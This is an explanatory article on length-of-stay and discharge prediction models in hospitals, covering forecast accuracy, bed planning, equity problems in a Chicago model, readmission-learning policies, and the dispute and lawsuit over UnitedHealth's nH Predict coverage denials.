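Training one model on both outcomes made little difference, although the team had expected it to do better than two separate models because death and recovery both free a bed. For emergency patients, a model that predicted combinations of the two outcomes raised the AUROC for length of stay from 0.716 to 0.726, but it didn't help for elective patients. A neural network that learned both tasks at once did no better than the separate boosted trees.

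Long emergency stays were especially hard to predict. The AUROC for remaining length of stay was 0.80 on the day after admission but 0.65 for patients who had already stayed more than a week. The team thinks this is because these patients are often waiting for social care, such as help at home, and the hospital's data contain little about its availability.

The team compared the model with discharge dates that clinicians entered in the record. For emergency patients, about one in five of these dates was correct. These patients left later than predicted in 54% of cases and earlier in 24%. Clinicians did better with elective patients, getting the day right 41% of the time.

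The model predicted a range of days, so the team converted the clinicians' predicted dates into the same ranges to compare them. For elective patients the two were about equally accurate, at 57% for the model and 59% for clinicians. For emergency patients the model was right 44% of the time and clinicians 40%. The results differed greatly between short and long stays. The table shows how often the model and clinicians were each right about emergency patients.

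| Actual remaining stay | Clinicians correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 days | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| 3–6 days | 56.0% | 28.8% |
| 7–14 days | 13.6% | 35.8% |
| More than 14 days | 2.2% | 36.7% |

Clinicians were much better at identifying patients who would leave in three to six days, while the model was much better at identifying long stays. This supports Hartford's practice of considering both clinicians' and the model's predictions. In Oxford, the model would have been useful mainly for alerting staff to discharge dates that were too early.

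The comparison has weaknesses. Clinicians had entered dates for fewer than 5% of admissions, and those patients tended to be older and sicker. Nobody had given the clinicians a standard method or asked them to compete with a model. The model also used diagnosis codes that coders assign at discharge, a kind of leakage that Ramadan and colleagues found in many studies of mortality. Wei and colleagues argue that clinicians would probably have known the diagnoses during the stay.

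### From individual patients to a bed forecast

A bed manager needs to know how many patients will leave, more than which ones. A hospital can estimate that number by adding up each patient's probability of discharge. Here is an invented ward with six patients.

| Patient | Chance of leaving within 24 hours | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Left |
| B | 80% | Left |
| C | 60% | Stayed |
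| D | 40% | Left |
| E | 20% | Stayed |
| F | 10% | Stayed |
| Total | 3.0 expected discharges | 3 discharges |

The bed forecast was exactly right. But if staff had used a 50% threshold to predict who would go home, they would have prepared C for a discharge that didn't happen and been unprepared for D's. The bed manager can ignore these two errors because they cancel out in the total, but D's discharge doesn't make up for the mistake about C.

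The total can also be wrong. If the patients' outcomes are independent, its typical error (the standard deviation) is the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each patient's probability. For this ward, it is about 1 patient, or a third of the expected total. For 50 such wards, the expected total is 150 and the typical error is 7, which is less than 5%, so forecasts for a whole hospital can be much more precise than forecasts for a ward.

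An earlier Oxford study found the same pattern in real data. In *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2024) estimated each patient's chance of leaving within 24 hours, then added up these chances across the four hospitals to forecast total discharges. The forecast for emergency admissions was off by an average of 7.2 discharges a day out of 146 (4.9%). For elective patients, the average error was 3.7 out of 41 (8.9%). But only 57% of the emergency patients the model classified as leaving within 24 hours actually did.

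A simple model predicted total daily discharges nearly as well as the full model. This logistic regression used only age, sex, day of the week and hours since admission. It ranked emergency patients much less accurately than the full model, with an AUROC of 0.708 instead of 0.860, but its error for the daily total was only 5.8%. A hospital that only wants a bed forecast may not need a complicated model. The simple model was much worse for decisions about individual patients, as only 29% of the emergency discharges it predicted were correct.

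Adding up probabilities works only if the model is well calibrated. If every probability is 20% too high, the total will also be 20% too high. Errors also don't cancel out when something affects many patients at once, such as a snowstorm or a shortage of nursing-home places. When the Oxford team applied its model to patients from 2021, after the pandemic began, the error for emergency discharges rose from 4.9% to 10.0%, although the AUROC fell only from 0.860 to 0.820.

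The Oxford team counted deaths and transfers to other hospitals as discharges because these also free a bed. That is reasonable for bed planning, but a doctor who reads "90% chance of discharge" needs to know whether the patient is likely to go home or die. Hartford avoids this confusion by estimating the risk of death separately.

A full capacity forecast also has to include new arrivals. Commercial products now offer forecasts for the whole hospital. *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations* (Pennic, 2026) describes one that predicts capacity and bottlenecks 72 hours ahead for two health systems, Duke Health and Queen's.

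### When a forecast becomes a deadline

Siwicki writes that Hartford uses its tool to "support accountability to the planned discharge date." Accountability can help when only a late form is keeping a patient in the hospital. But staff could also start to treat the date as a deadline and send patients home too early, or stop looking for reasons to keep them longer.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast would cause this problem. If 100 patients each have an 80% chance of leaving within 48 hours, about 20 will typically stay longer. Some of them may have developed a fever or had a worrying blood test, and their longer stays aren't evidence that the model failed or that the staff were slow. If managers ask the team to explain each "missed" date, doctors have a reason to discharge borderline patients they are unsure about.

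Discharge models also learn when patients left, which is not necessarily when it was safe to leave. If a hospital responds to the forecasts by discharging patients earlier and then retrains the model on those stays, the new model will predict even earlier discharges. Accuracy tests would not reveal this feedback loop, because the model would correctly predict the hospital's new discharge times.

The forecasts may also partly reflect decisions doctors have already made. In the 2024 Oxford study, the strongest predictors included the number of oral medicines a patient had received in the past day and whether they had just finished a course of antibiotics. Doctors often switch patients from a drip to tablets when preparing to send them home. A forecast based on such signs is useful to a bed manager, but it is weak evidence that a doctor who wants to delay a discharge is wrong.

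The same study found that forecasts were less accurate for patients over 80, those with several serious illnesses and those who had already been in the hospital for some time. These patients are also likely to have the most trouble at home if they leave too soon.

Many hospitals have tried a simpler target, discharging patients before noon, although NEJM Clinician notes that they lacked convincing evidence that it works. *Are you struggling with early discharges*, in Today's Hospitalist, describes an attempt at Hamilton Medical Center in Georgia, where doctors were supposed to file at least 40% of discharge orders by 11 a.m. They met the target, partly by filing conditional orders, such as ones that required a specialist to clear the patient first.

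*Doctor's Orders* (Dutta, Hasler and Jaffer, 2020) describes an effort at an academic medical center that more than doubled the number of discharge orders written by 11 a.m. Patients left only slightly earlier, and the wait between the order and departure grew. A noon target could even lengthen stays if a doctor keeps a patient who is ready at 4 p.m. until the next morning. Both accounts show that staff can meet a target without achieving its purpose, though neither shows that patients were harmed, and these targets concerned the time of day rather than the date.

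An insurer can also add to the pressure from outside the hospital by using a predicted length of stay to decide when to stop paying. Hospitals can use forecasts to decide which patients get help with their discharge first. The University of Chicago's hospital found that this could put poorer patients at a disadvantage.

More hospitals are adopting similar tools. Woods (2026) reports in *Sentara hospitals are using AI to help monitor patients, determine discharge timelines* that Sentara, a Virginia-based health system, has begun using technology from the company Regard, and that more than 150 hospitals use this technology in some form. Virginia lawmakers are considering how to regulate AI in health care.

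A hospital could reduce the risk by showing staff a probability instead of a single date, and by letting a doctor record "not medically ready" without having to justify it to a manager. It could also list the patients whose discharge it moved earlier after staff disagreed with the model, then check how many returned to any hospital or died within 30 days. It would need a comparison group to interpret those numbers, ideally from units that receive the forecasts at randomly chosen times.

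## Postal codes in a length-of-stay model at the University of Chicago

University of Chicago Medicine planned to let a model's forecasts determine which patients got help, whereas Hartford's staff discuss each patient's forecast before deciding what to do. The model would identify the patients likely to go home soonest, and the hospital would assign them a case manager to deal with anything that might delay their discharge. Before the hospital used the model, its developers realized the plan would favor patients from richer, mostly white neighborhoods over patients from poor, mostly Black ones.

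### What the developers found

Nordling's *A fairer way forward for AI in health care* describes work, begun in late 2017, in which data scientists trained an algorithm on three years of the hospital's records to see what best predicted length of stay. They started with clinical data alone. When they added other information, the patient's postal code was one of the best predictors. The postal codes associated with longer stays were in poor and predominantly African American neighborhoods. The team couldn't tell why patients from those areas stayed longer. They may have been sicker when they arrived, or less likely to get the drugs they needed.

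Marshall Chin, a physician and professor of health care ethics who worked on the project, recalls in the University of Chicago's *How algorithms can create inequality in health care, and how to fix it* that the analysts were "horrified" when they saw what the model would have done. They then began working with James Williams, the hospital's director of diversity, inclusion and equity, and with its Diversity and Equity Committee.

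Chin also wrote about the case with researchers from Google in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018), which credits the data scientists and the committee's experts jointly with identifying the problem. The two groups then designed a checklist for building and deploying models. John Fahrenbach, one of the hospital's data scientists, told Nordling that his unit now works closely with the equity department, according to the longer version of the article, which Low (2019) reposted as *How AI Could Further Health Care Inequality*. In 2022 a University of Chicago group that included Fahrenbach, Williams and Chin published a general framework for considering equity in such models.

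All of this comes from the team or from a journalist who interviewed its members. They don't report how much the postal code improved the model's accuracy, how many patients would have lost help, or whether a revised model later shortened anyone's stay. Rajkomar and colleagues present the case as an imaginary hospital and name the real one only in their conclusion. The team caught the problem before launch, so the case shows a harm that the hospital avoided, and nobody measured how large it would have been.

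### Why an accurate prediction could misdirect help

Adding postal codes made the model's forecasts more accurate, because patients from the poorer areas stayed longer. The problem was how the hospital planned to use the forecasts, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the forecasts themselves were wrong.

Patients may spend part of a long stay waiting for somewhere safe to go. Imagine two patients who have recovered equally well from surgery on a broken hip. One has a husband at home and a bathroom on the ground floor. The other lives alone up three flights of stairs and has to wait four days for a place in a rehabilitation center. A good model will predict that the first patient will leave sooner. Under the Chicago plan, the first patient would get the case manager, although the second needs far more help from one.

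The hospital could also have used the same forecasts to direct help to patients from poorer areas. In the following invented example, a hospital has 200 inpatients, half from a richer area and half from a poorer one, and the model correctly predicts how long each will stay.

| | Expected to leave soon | Expected to stay longer |
|---|---|---|
| Richer area | 60 | 40 |
| Poorer area | 40 | 60 |

If case managers help the 100 patients predicted to leave soon, 60 of them will come from the richer area. If they use the same model, with the same accuracy, to help the other 100 instead, 60 will come from the poorer area.

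The original plan made some sense, because a patient who is nearly ready to leave may need only a prescription or a ride home, and arranging that can free a bed the same day. Chin told Nordling that efficiency, "in isolation," was a worthy goal. But many patients who are likely to leave soon would do so without help. Helping the patients with the longest expected stays also has a drawback, because some of them need weeks of treatment that no case manager can shorten. Neither list ranks patients by how much help would change their stay. Researchers have studied that kind of ranking for follow-up calls at Kaiser Permanente.

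Deleting the postal code would probably have reduced the imbalance, but some would have remained if other variables, such as the type of insurance, also reflected where patients lived. Rajkomar and colleagues advise against simply leaving out a patient's group, both for this reason and because it can make predictions worse for everyone. If case managers had instead helped patients with long expected stays, using the postal code would have directed more help to poor neighborhoods, and deleting it would have taken some of that help away.

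Hospitals have few better measures of poverty than postal codes. American hospitals can record problems with housing, employment or education using diagnosis codes called Z codes, but they seldom do. Chatterjee, Macneal and Roberts studied these codes among Medicare patients admitted in 2022. Staff had recorded one for 1.5% of the patients with the most complex medical needs and 2.8% of those with the least, according to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Sicker people tend to have more social problems, so the codes seem to be missing most often for the patients most likely to have those problems. A model that relied on the codes would treat many poor patients as if they had no social problems.

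Medical histories can be incomplete too. Chin points out that poorer patients may go to his hospital for one admission and to Chicago's public hospital, Stroger, for the next, while richer patients tend to get all their care in one place. A model trained on one hospital's records therefore has less information about poorer patients, and its forecasts for them may be less accurate.

Chin also suggests setting different thresholds for different groups so that each gets its fair share of case managers. In the invented hospital, this could mean helping the 50 patients from each area who are likely to leave soonest. That would remove the imbalance in numbers, but the case managers would still spend their time on the easiest discharges in both areas. Equal shares are also only one measure of fairness, and different measures can conflict, as studies of readmission scores in Maryland and Florida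 show.

UC Davis Health (2025) describes BE-FAIR, a more recent model that identifies people who may benefit from care management before their health problems lead to an emergency visit or a hospital stay. It doesn't predict length of stay, but a high score makes a patient more likely to get help, whereas a long predicted stay in Chicago would have made help less likely.

### How much longer Black and poorer patients stay

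*Racial/ethnic and socioeconomic variations in hospital length of stay* (Ghosh, Geisler and Ibrahim, 2021) found the same pattern in a much larger study of 1,432,683 medical and surgical discharges in New York from 2014, though the differences in stay were small. The study had no data on individual incomes, so it used the median household income of each patient's postal code, a proxy similar to the one in the Chicago model. The table shows average stays in days, adjusted for age, sex, insurance, recorded illnesses, diagnosis, urgency and hospital.

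| Patients | Went home | Went elsewhere, such as a nursing home |
|---|---|---|
| White | 4.98 | 6.74 |
| Black | 5.23 | 6.97 |
| Wealthiest quarter of postal codes | 4.92 | 6.77 |
| Poorest quarter of postal codes | 5.09 | 6.83 |

Among patients who went home, Black patients stayed about six hours longer than white patients, and those from the poorest areas stayed about four hours longer than those from the wealthiest. Hispanic and white patients did not differ significantly in length of stay. Because the adjustment compares patients within the same hospital, poorer patients going to slower hospitals can't explain the gaps.

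A four-hour gap is surprisingly small if postal code was one of the best predictors in Chicago. Dividing a state's postal codes into four income groups may hide large differences between individual neighborhoods. Adjusting for insurance and illness also removes part of the difference that a model without that information would pick up from the postal code. Or the effect may be stronger in Chicago, but the team hasn't published the figures needed to tell.

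The New York data can't fully explain the longer stays either. In the records, white patients were older and had more chronic illnesses than Black patients, which should have made their stays longer. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that hospitals record fewer of the illnesses that Black and Hispanic patients have. If so, patients needed some of the extra six hours for treatment, and a case manager could not have shortened that time. The income gap was smaller among patients who went to nursing homes and other facilities (0.06 days) than among those who went home (0.16 days), so a shortage of nursing-home places was probably not the main cause. However, the study didn't record what patients were waiting for, and it left out homeless patients, who may have the hardest time finding somewhere to go.

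Among patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, the racial difference was reversed. White patients who went home stayed 5.54 days, compared with 5.50 for Black patients and 5.35 for Hispanic patients. A hospital therefore can't assume that a postal code or any other proxy will work the same way for its patients as it did in Chicago.

### What happens when a hospital retrains its model

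If the Chicago hospital had gone ahead, the help it gave patients would soon have changed its records. If stays averaged four days for patients from a richer area and five for those from a poorer one, and case managers then cut half a day from the richer group's stays, the gap would grow from 1 day to 1.5. A model retrained on the new records would rank patients from the richer area even further ahead, and they would get even more help. The model's forecasts could stay accurate throughout, as in the feedback loop that could affect Hartford's discharge dates.

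A retrained model can also be wrong without anyone finding out. *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (Liu, Schechtman and colleagues, 2026) studies hospitals that use predicted readmission risk to decide whom to discharge. If a patient goes home on day 3 and returns a week later, the hospital never learns whether two more days would have prevented the readmission. And if the hospital always discharges one group of patients by day 3, it has no data on longer stays for that group, no matter how many of them it treats. A model that underestimates the value of those extra days will keep recommending early discharge, so the hospital never collects the data that could correct it.

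For each type of patient, Liu and colleagues define a risk curve *r*(*ℓ*), the probability of readmission after discharge on day *ℓ*. In its simplest form, the curve follows the equation

ln(*r*(*ℓ*) / (1 − *r*(*ℓ*))) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*ℓ*,

where *b*₀ sets the starting level of risk and *b*₁ is negative, so that each extra day lowers it. One of the curves in their simulations starts at 70% and falls to 30% on day 8, the longest stay they allow. The equation gives these values:

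| Day of discharge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of readmission | 70% | 65% | 59% | 53% | 47% | 41% | 35% | 30% |

This is consistent with LACE, which adds points for a longer stay, because LACE compares different patients, and those who stay longer tend to be sicker. The risk curve describes how another day in hospital would affect the same type of patient. Ordinary hospital records reflect both the differences between patients and the effect of extra days, so a hospital that fitted this curve to its past discharges without accounting for how sick each patient was could conclude that longer stays cause readmissions.

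### A fixed threshold or a target number of patients

A hospital could use the curve to discharge every patient whose estimated risk has fallen below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 30%, no patient on the curve above would qualify before day 8, when everyone has to leave. The hospital would see outcomes only for eight-day stays. A steep curve and a nearly flat one would fit those outcomes equally well if both passed through 30% on day 8. In the simulation of this case, the retrained model's typical error remained at about 11 percentage points.

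A threshold doesn't always stop a model from learning. With a threshold of 50%, the typical error in the same simulation was only about 1 point. Liu and colleagues explain that a model can learn when small changes in its estimates move the day on which patients qualify, because the hospital then sees the results of several different lengths of stay. But a hospital would need to know the true curve to tell in advance whether its threshold would allow this.

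The alternative is to discharge patients until a target number remain, which the paper calls a "discharge-up-to" policy. If the target is 30 and the ward has 34 patients, four go home. If it has 29, only patients who have reached the maximum stay go home. Patients whose risk would fall least if they stayed longer leave first, even if their current risk is high. The same type of patient might leave on day 3 in a busy week and on day 6 in a quiet one, so the hospital learns about the outcomes of both lengths of stay without running an experiment.

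This depends on the number of arrivals varying. In a small ward with a target of six, for example, exactly one patient from group A and one from group B might arrive each day. If the current model underestimates how much group B gains from longer stays, the ward can settle into holding eight patients every morning and discharging two, always a group B patient on day 3 and a group A patient on day 5. No group B patient then reaches day 4, so retraining can't correct the model.

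Liu and colleagues prove that random arrivals prevent this trap under certain conditions. Any number of patients, including none, must have some chance of arriving on a given day. Nobody can leave on the day they arrive, everyone must leave by the maximum stay, and at least one type of new arrival must have no higher priority for discharge than anyone else. The hospital must break ties at random. Every type of patient then has some chance of leaving on every possible day, because a large enough surge of arrivals could force a patient out on any of those days, while a run of days without arrivals would let the same patient stay until the maximum.

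"Some chance" may mean a very small chance. In the more realistic simulation, an average of 6.5 patients arrive each day, so a day with no arrivals would occur about once every two years. The proof shows that the estimates will eventually be right, but not how long that will take. It also requires the true risk to follow the kind of curve the hospital is fitting. If the risk follows a different kind of curve, the hospital has to give more weight to outcomes from rarely observed lengths of stay, which requires knowing how likely each patient was to be discharged on each day.

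### What the simulations found

Liu and colleagues have not tried the policy on real patients. For their more realistic test, they used records from an Indiana hospital, where about 9% of patients were Black, to create simulated patients and a "true" risk curve. They altered the starting model so that it underestimated both Black patients' risk and the amount by which longer stays would reduce that risk. The simulation ran for 50 rounds of 60 days, a little over eight years, with retraining after each round.

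By the second round, the target policy had the lowest prediction error. At the end, its error was 24% lower than that of the best fixed threshold and 25% lower than that of a threshold that varied with crowding. The typical error fell from about 12 percentage points to 9. The combined penalty for readmissions and overcrowding was about a third lower than with the best fixed threshold. This advantage disappeared when the team made the penalty for readmissions 25 times as large relative to crowding, because the best policy was then to keep nearly everyone for the full eight days.

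The paper's summary also reports that racial disparities in readmission costs fell by 38% to 63%. The exact figures are uncertain, since the main text gives a reduction of at least 57%, along with a 32% reduction in prediction error. The paper adjusts these costs by subtracting the risk each patient would still have after a maximum stay, which leaves only the part that more days in the hospital could have prevented. By this measure, white patients were at a disadvantage, and the policy narrowed the gap mainly by bringing their costs closer to those of Black patients.

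Black patients still had higher readmission costs before the adjustment, and the target policy did not significantly reduce that gap. It also did not reduce the difference in prediction error between the two groups, although the model became more accurate for both. Liu and colleagues suggest that Black patients may gain less from extra days in the hospital because of unequal access to care afterward. If so, a policy that first discharges the patients who gain least from staying could send Black patients home earlier with a high risk of returning. The researchers recommend combining such a policy with measures to improve access to care.

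The policy would create its data by discharging patients earlier when the ward was crowded and later when it was quiet, even if their medical needs were the same. Crowding already affects discharges in many hospitals, but a formal policy would make it part of the decision for every patient. Before using one, a real hospital would also have to show that the longer stays were worthwhile and that the patients it sent home on busy days were ready to leave.

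## Predicted nursing-home stays and coverage denials at UnitedHealth

Many older Americans are too weak to go straight home from the hospital, so they first move to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing care or rehabilitation. Traditional Medicare pays for these stays directly, but in Medicare Advantage, which covered more than 31 million people in 2023, private insurers decide how many days to pay for. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, owns a model called nH Predict that forecasts how long a patient will stay. Hartford's forecasts help hospital staff prepare for a discharge, but patients and their families accuse UnitedHealth of using its forecasts to cut off payment.

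Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the practice in a 2023 series that was a Pulitzer Prize finalist. They drew on internal documents, court files and interviews with former employees. UnitedHealth disputes much of what they reported, and a lawsuit over the denials has not yet gone to trial.

### Who decides when a stay ends

Traditional Medicare typically allows up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the main condition: a patient must need skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and have no practical way to get it outside a nursing home. Someone who needs physical therapy twice a week, or who could have it at home, doesn't qualify.

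Insurers have some reason to question long stays. For decades, nursing homes made more money by keeping patients longer, and some billed Medicare for care that patients didn't need. Most patients also want to go home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. But Medicare Advantage insurers save money when patients leave sooner, so their incentive is the opposite of the nursing homes'.

The insurer usually decides while the patient is still in the facility, so a patient who loses coverage must leave or pay. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022 and could not begin physical therapy until the bones had partly healed. According to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), UnitedHealth paid for his care from July 1 to July 20 and then stopped, saying more days were not medically necessary. His family appealed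 without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. Their lawyers don't say what nH Predict had forecast for him, so his case alone can't show that the forecast caused the denial.

### How nH Predict works

The model came from naviHealth, a company founded by Tom Scully, who had run the federal agency in charge of Medicare. UnitedHealth's insurance plans began using naviHealth's services in July 2019. UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020 for $2.5 billion and has since renamed it Home & Community Care. Other insurers used naviHealth, including Humana, which faces a similar lawsuit.

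nH Predict takes details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, and looks for similar people in a database of 6 million past patients. It then produces a six-page report with an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. The report also covers how much therapy the patient may need, how much function they may regain, and where similar patients went afterward.

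Nobody outside the company can tell how accurate these forecasts are. Ross and Herman found that naviHealth had published no study of the model's performance and had not disclosed where its data came from or which kinds of patients the data covered. No AUROC or calibration figure is public, so the model can't be compared with the hospital models on these measures.

UnitedHealth describes a process in which people make the decisions. About 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals, follow patients during their stays. They use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies for coverage. At each review, the coordinator can approve more days but can't deny them. Coordinators refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who decide whether to end coverage.

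### What UnitedHealth admits and what it denies

UnitedHealth has consistently said since 2023 that nH Predict guides care and that physicians make coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria. The table compares this position with the main claims against the company. The company's denials of those claims come from its court filings, including UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

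| Claim | Evidence | UnitedHealth's response |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators use the forecast when scheduling reviews | The company's own court filing | Admits |
| naviHealth's goal for 2023 was to keep stays within 1% of the forecast | Internal documents that STAT obtained | Denies |
| Staff who missed the goal risked discipline or dismissal | Former employees' accounts | Denies |
| Physicians relied on the forecast when denying coverage | Internal messages, former employees' accounts and one patient's records from another insurer | Denies |
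| The company issued new denials as soon as patients won appeals | Patients' and families' accounts | Denies |

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was the patient whose records mention the forecast. In 2019, nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate in arguing that she no longer qualified. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

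This is the strongest public evidence that a physician used the forecast in a coverage decision, but it concerns another insurer and predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth. UnitedHealth denies that medical directors rely on the forecast, but its denial is weaker for stays already under way. In its 2026 memorandum, the company says that medical directors have "never" relied on nH Predict to deny care at the prior authorization stage, before a stay begins. For stays already under way, it says only that they do not rely on it, which leaves open whether they did in the past. The difference may only reflect the lawyers' phrasing, but it is relevant to Walter's case, which involved a stay already under way.

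Even if physicians sign every denial, the forecast can affect who loses coverage. Two patients may be equally well on day 17, though one was forecast to stay 16 days and the other 25. If coordinators schedule reviews around the forecasts, a physician may consider ending the first patient's coverage a week before anyone reviews the second's. A goal of staying within 1% of the forecast would also give coordinators a reason to refer the first patient to a physician instead of approving more days.

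Several former employees told Ross and Herman that the model helped them understand what patients needed, but they objected to how managers used it, especially after UnitedHealth took over. In 2021, staff complained that physicians were denying coverage to patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, against the coordinators' recommendations. A supervisor replied that one of the physicians "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A naviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

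### Why an average makes a bad limit

A forecast based on similar patients describes what usually happens to such people. It doesn't say how many days a particular patient needs. Suppose ten patients look alike to the model and need these numbers of days in a nursing home:

6, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 15, 19, 27 and 42.

The average is 16, so a forecast of 16 days for each patient would correctly predict the 160 days the group needs. But if the insurer stops paying after day 16, the last three patients lose 40 days of care between them, a quarter of the group's total. The seven who needed less time don't use their leftover days, so the average stay falls to 12.

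Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, told STAT that patients who are sicker than average could lose coverage too soon. She added that a patient's condition can change suddenly during a stay, which a forecast made on arrival can't anticipate.

As with Hartford's discharge forecasts, a feedback loop could shorten the limit over time. If the insurer added the shortened stays to its database, the next forecast would be 12 days, and stopping payment at 12 days would reduce the average stay to 10.4 days. It isn't known whether naviHealth adds such stays to its database or corrects for denials.

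Sometimes a patient's record shows that the average doesn't apply. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. nH Predict forecast a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealth stopped paying a few days after the predicted discharge date, when staff still had to move her with a mechanical lift. She stayed for nearly three months, and her bill reached almost $40,000 before a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full. In another case, which a nursing-home association reported to the Senate, the forecast was 13.2 days for a patient whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days beyond that.

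The 1% goal would be hard to meet even with an excellent model. In the invented group, stays typically differ from the average by about 10 days (the standard deviation). For a coordinator with 100 such patients, the average stay would vary by about 10 / √100 = 1 day through chance alone, or roughly 6% of the forecast. That average would fall within 1% of the forecast about one time in eight. It is unclear from STAT's account whether the goal applied to each patient or to a coordinator's average. Applying it to each patient would be stricter, since 1% of 16 days is less than four hours.

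### The alleged 90% error rate

The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) accused UnitedHealth of using a model that it knew had "a 90% error rate." The number comes from the plaintiffs' belief, stated in the amended complaint, that patients who appeal a denial win more than 90% of the time, either within the company or before an administrative law judge, who hears disputes over government benefits. They make this claim "upon information and belief," which means they have yet to prove it. UnitedHealth says the figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market, not its own plans.

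Even if the 90% figure is correct, it covers only denials that patients appealed. The plaintiffs also say that patients appeal about 0.2% of denials. If both figures are right, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. Those appeals would not show whether the other 9,980 denials were wrong. The table shows how little a 90% success rate reveals about all denials at different appeal rates, assuming that every successful appeal means the denial was wrong.

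| Share of denials appealed | Appeals won, out of 10,000 denials | Lowest possible share of wrong denials | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18 | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 900 | 9% | 99% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 45% | 95% |

If patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *r* of those appeals, the share of denials that were wrong lies between *ar* and 1 − *a*(1 − *r*).

The 0.2% figure is also unreliable here because it comes from a study of 2021 Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage plans. Healthcare Dive repeated the figure in its report on the lawsuit without making that distinction. The real appeal rate for UnitedHealth's nursing-home denials isn't public.

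Appealed denials may also differ from the rest. Patients with a strong case have more reason to appeal, which would make the 90% figure too high for denials in general. But patients with dementia, or with no relatives to help, may be unable to appeal even when they badly need more care.

Winning an appeal doesn't always mean that the original decision was wrong. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually pays or fails to defend itself once a case reaches a judge. If so, some of those wins show only that the company chose not to fight. Lokken and three other plaintiffs, Glennette Kell, Darlene Buckner and Carol Clemens, won two of their six appeals, a lower rate than the 90% figure suggests. These four aren't a representative sample, though, because people who lost their appeals had more reason to sue.

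The 90% figure measures errors in denials, not in nH Predict's forecasts. To find the tool's error rate, researchers would need to compare its forecasts with how long patients needed to stay, including all those who left without a dispute.

An independent review could estimate how many denials were wrong. Clinicians would review a random sample of all denials, whether or not the patient appealed, mixed with some approvals. They would read each patient's records up to the date of the decision and apply Medicare's criteria without seeing the forecast or knowing what the insurer had decided. If they judged 120 of 400 denials to be wrong, the error rate would be about 30%, give or take 4.5 percentage points.

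That review wouldn't show whether the forecasts had influenced the decisions. Denials clustered around the forecast date would be suspicious, but some clustering would occur anyway if coordinators use that date to schedule reviews. A better test would compare patients who had the same medical needs on the same day of their stay but different forecasts. If those with shorter forecasts lost coverage more often, the forecasts were probably affecting the decisions.

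### Medicare's rules and the Senate's findings

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains that Medicare's rules require insurers to consider a patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes when deciding whether care is reasonable or necessary. An insurer can't replace this assessment with the average stay of similar patients. In April 2023, regulators finalized a rule requiring Medicare Advantage plans to follow traditional Medicare's coverage rules.

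In February 2024, regulators issued guidance that algorithms can help predict what patients need but can't be the sole basis for a coverage decision, according to a summary in Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The word "sole" leaves room for dispute, because an insurer can point to a physician's signature on each denial. A California law that took effect in January 2025 uses a similar standard, but it may do little for Medicare Advantage patients because the Minnesota court has held that federal rules override several state laws on how insurers handle claims. In February 2025, the court still treated the federal requirement to consider individual patients as binding.

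An October 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites this finding.

The increase justifies further investigation, but it can't show how much nH Predict contributed, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, and the pandemic began a few months later. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, where patients also go to recover, so it would help to compare denials by type of facility. If denials rose just as much where the company didn't use the model, something else was probably responsible.

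### The lawsuit so far

The estates of Lokken and another patient, Dale Tetzloff, filed the case on November 14, 2023, the day STAT reported the 1% goal. They want to represent everyone who lost benefits because of nH Predict. The amended complaint added more patients and made seven legal claims.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let two of the seven legal claims proceed. UnitedHealth had argued that the patients should first have completed Medicare's appeals process, which none of them had. Tunheim waived that requirement because some patients had allegedly suffered serious harm while waiting, and because the company had allegedly issued repeated denials and paid late-stage claims, which would have made it almost impossible to finish the process. At this stage he had to assume that the allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't confirm them.

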